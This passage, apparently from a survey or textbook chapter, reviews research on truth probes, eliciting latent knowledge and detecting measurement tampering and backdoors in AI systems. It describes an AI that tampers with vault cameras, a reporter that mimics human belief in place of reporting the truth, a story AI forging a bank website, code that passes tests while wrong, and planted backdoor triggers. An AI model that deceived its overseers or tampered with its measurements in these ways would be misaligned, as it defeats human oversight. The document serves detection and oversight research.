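A similar dispute concerns *truth probes*, which researchers train to separate true statements from false ones. A reliable truth probe could detect when a model outputs a statement it represents as false. But early probes may have learned the form of the sentences. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. In response, Marks and Tegmark (2024) found directions that did transfer across topics and sentence structures.

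Poulis and colleagues found that both results can occur in one model, depending on the layer. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were nearly perfect on ordinary sentences from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, their AUC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning they almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. From the middle layers on, the probes worked on both kinds of sentence.

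A feature that registers only whether the city and the country belong together would have an AUC near 0 on negated sentences, because it would misclassify every one. For example, it would label "Paris is not in Australia" false because Paris and Australia do not match. It would still classify every ordinary sentence correctly, such as "Paris is in France", so a test set without negations cannot distinguish it from a feature for truth.

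*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) argues that failures on negation depend more on the language model than on the probe. It counts any AUC above 0.5 as successful transfer, a low threshold. Poulis and colleagues summarize its results as strong transfer across logical changes to a sentence and weaker transfer to question-answering datasets.

The prompt template also affects the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each simple factual statement, the truth direction was almost at right angles to the one found without the instruction. Differently worded instructions produced directions similar to each other. Probes trained without the instruction also lost accuracy at some layers when the team added it.

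The loss of accuracy is the stronger evidence, because angles between probes can mislead. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10). Their cosine similarity is −0.98, so they seem nearly opposite. But if the embeddings vary only in the first number, both probes rank every statement in the same order. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a cosine similarity that weights each direction by how much the test embeddings vary along it. The weighted similarity explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary version. The same caution applies to Noël's figure of 0.37, although his scores also changed with the framing.

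A probe can fail on new text because the information has moved to another direction in the model's activations or because it is no longer there. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, distinguished these cases by training new probes on the altered text. They added typos, changed the word order or translated the statements, and tested ten models. On the original version of one dataset, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had AUCs of at least 0.96. The new probes had lower AUCs when the altered text was more unusual for the model, so a change of direction cannot be the whole explanation. Some of the loss may come from automatic translation and editing, which can garble a statement's meaning.

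Ying and colleagues offer the best defence of a general truth signal. They trained probes on five kinds of truth, including definitions, facts about the world and facts within fiction. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on two further datasets. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the user's expectations and counted as the lie.

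The second dataset separates literal truth from what the user expected. A probe that tracked truth would score close to 0 on it and one that tracked expectation would score close to 1, so a score of 0.55 fits neither.

A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on narrow data fail to find it. But they also suggest that their general directions may be combinations of separate features. For example, if truth changed only the first number of an embedding for scientific claims and only the second for fictional ones, a probe that added the two numbers would work on both, even though the model had no common feature for truth. A better test is to leave one kind of lie out of training, as researchers do with hospitals. Ying and colleagues' probes for the five kinds of truth failed that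 test on both kinds of lying.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider questions whose answers people cannot check, unlike the question of whether Paris is in France. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the *predictor*, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system chooses actions whose forecast looks good to people.

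Some actions might let a thief take a diamond while a camera keeps showing it in place. A model that correctly predicts the camera's images in such a case probably has to represent the tampering internally. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of getting the model to report such information.

The obvious approach is to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about it. People can supply correct answers for simple cases, including tampering clumsy enough for them to see. The table shows how three possible reporters would answer "Is the diamond still there?"

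| Situation | Reads the camera | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen in plain view | No | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, obvious tampering | Yes | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, undetectable tampering | Yes | Yes | No |

The *direct translator*, the reporter people want, converts the predictor's information into an answer. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. Examples of obvious tampering rule out a reporter that only reads the camera. But the direct translator and the human simulator agree on every case that people can label correctly, so they have the same training error and the data does not favor either one.

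In the two-hospital example, a few sick patients at hospital B were enough to separate the disease feature from the hospital feature. A similar fix would not work here, because the cases that would separate the reporters are exactly the ones people would label wrongly. Adding them would make matters worse, since the human simulator would reproduce the wrong labels and get a lower error. It also gets a lower error by reproducing ordinary labelling mistakes, much as a reward model can learn its raters' habits.

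More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on this, since a capable enough system might fool all the cameras.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of the argument. Their example is a system that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. Suppose the station's wind gauge jams and always shows no wind. If the developers check answers about wind against a second station, they reward the system for ignoring the jammed gauge and inferring the wind from other measurements. But if no station records sunshine, they cannot base any reward on whether the sun shone.

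According to the theorem, a training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on the system's behaviour cannot guarantee an honest system, even when all the feedback is correct. A system that imitates the evaluation process can always do as well as an honest one. Training might still happen to produce the direct translator, so the theorem does not imply that honesty is unlikely. It also does not rule out methods that examine a model's internal state, though the disputes over truth probes show how difficult that is.

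### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test of such methods. Each example in its four datasets has a text, several measurements and a true outcome. In the *trusted* examples, the measurements always match the outcome. In some *untrusted* examples, called *fake positives*, every measurement is positive although the outcome is negative. A detector is allowed to train on the measurements of untrusted examples but not on their true outcomes. Its score is the AUC for ranking real positives above fake ones.

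| Dataset | Measurements | True outcome | Example of a fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Three checks printed by a computer program | The program's vault still contains the diamond | The program removes the diamond and fakes the checks |
| Stories | What three audits would find | An AI in the story reaches its profit target | The AI forges the bank's website |
| Text properties | Three features of an edited text | The original text met a certain condition | Other edits added the same features |
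| Functions | Results of test cases | A piece of code is correct | Wrong code passes every test |

Roger and colleagues first trained language models to predict the measurements, then tried several ways to extract the true outcome from the embeddings. One was to train a probe on only the trusted examples. On the stories, this probe scored well below 0.5, so what it had learned from simple cases tended to give the wrong answer on harder ones.

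A second method trains a probe to separate trusted examples from ones in which the measurements disagree, for instance when a thief fools two checks out of three, in the hope that successful tampering looks like failed tampering. This was the best method on the stories and the text properties, but it performed much worse than a probe trained on the true outcomes.

A third method erases the direction that indicates whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted examples. It beat the simple baselines on the stories, but by a smaller margin than the second method did. As with erasing the hospital from X-ray embeddings, erasing this direction can also remove part of the wanted signal, because the measurements usually agree with the outcome.

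Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond dataset. None helped much on the function dataset, where the language model predicted the test results poorly to begin with. The function dataset is the closest to a problem programmers already face, so the success on diamonds may not carry over to practical cases.

The benchmark has other limits. The researchers wrote the tampering into the diamond programs themselves instead of training a system to tamper. For the stories and the text properties, GPT-4's answers serve as the "true" outcomes, so a detector could score well by learning GPT-4's judgment, much as a classifier can learn an annotator's.

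*Mechanistic anomaly detection*, a related line of work that goes back to Christiano and Xu (2022), looks for outputs that a model reached in an unusual way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) does this by measuring how well trusted examples account for a new output. It tests the method mostly on *backdoors*, which are hidden triggers planted in a model. For example, a network might label a picture an aeroplane because it shows one or because it contains the trigger, and the trusted data support only the first explanation. The method also did well at detecting unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to fool the network. However, a planted trigger may be easier to detect than tampering that a system discovers for itself.

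Outside language models, *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) uses cause and effect to tell a faulty measurement from a real change. If a thermometer shows that a freezer has warmed up, checking the food inside shows whether the reading is right, because the food thaws only if the freezer really has warmed up. This check requires knowing what the true temperature affects and measuring that effect separately, and in the vault the system may have tampered with the separate measurement as well.
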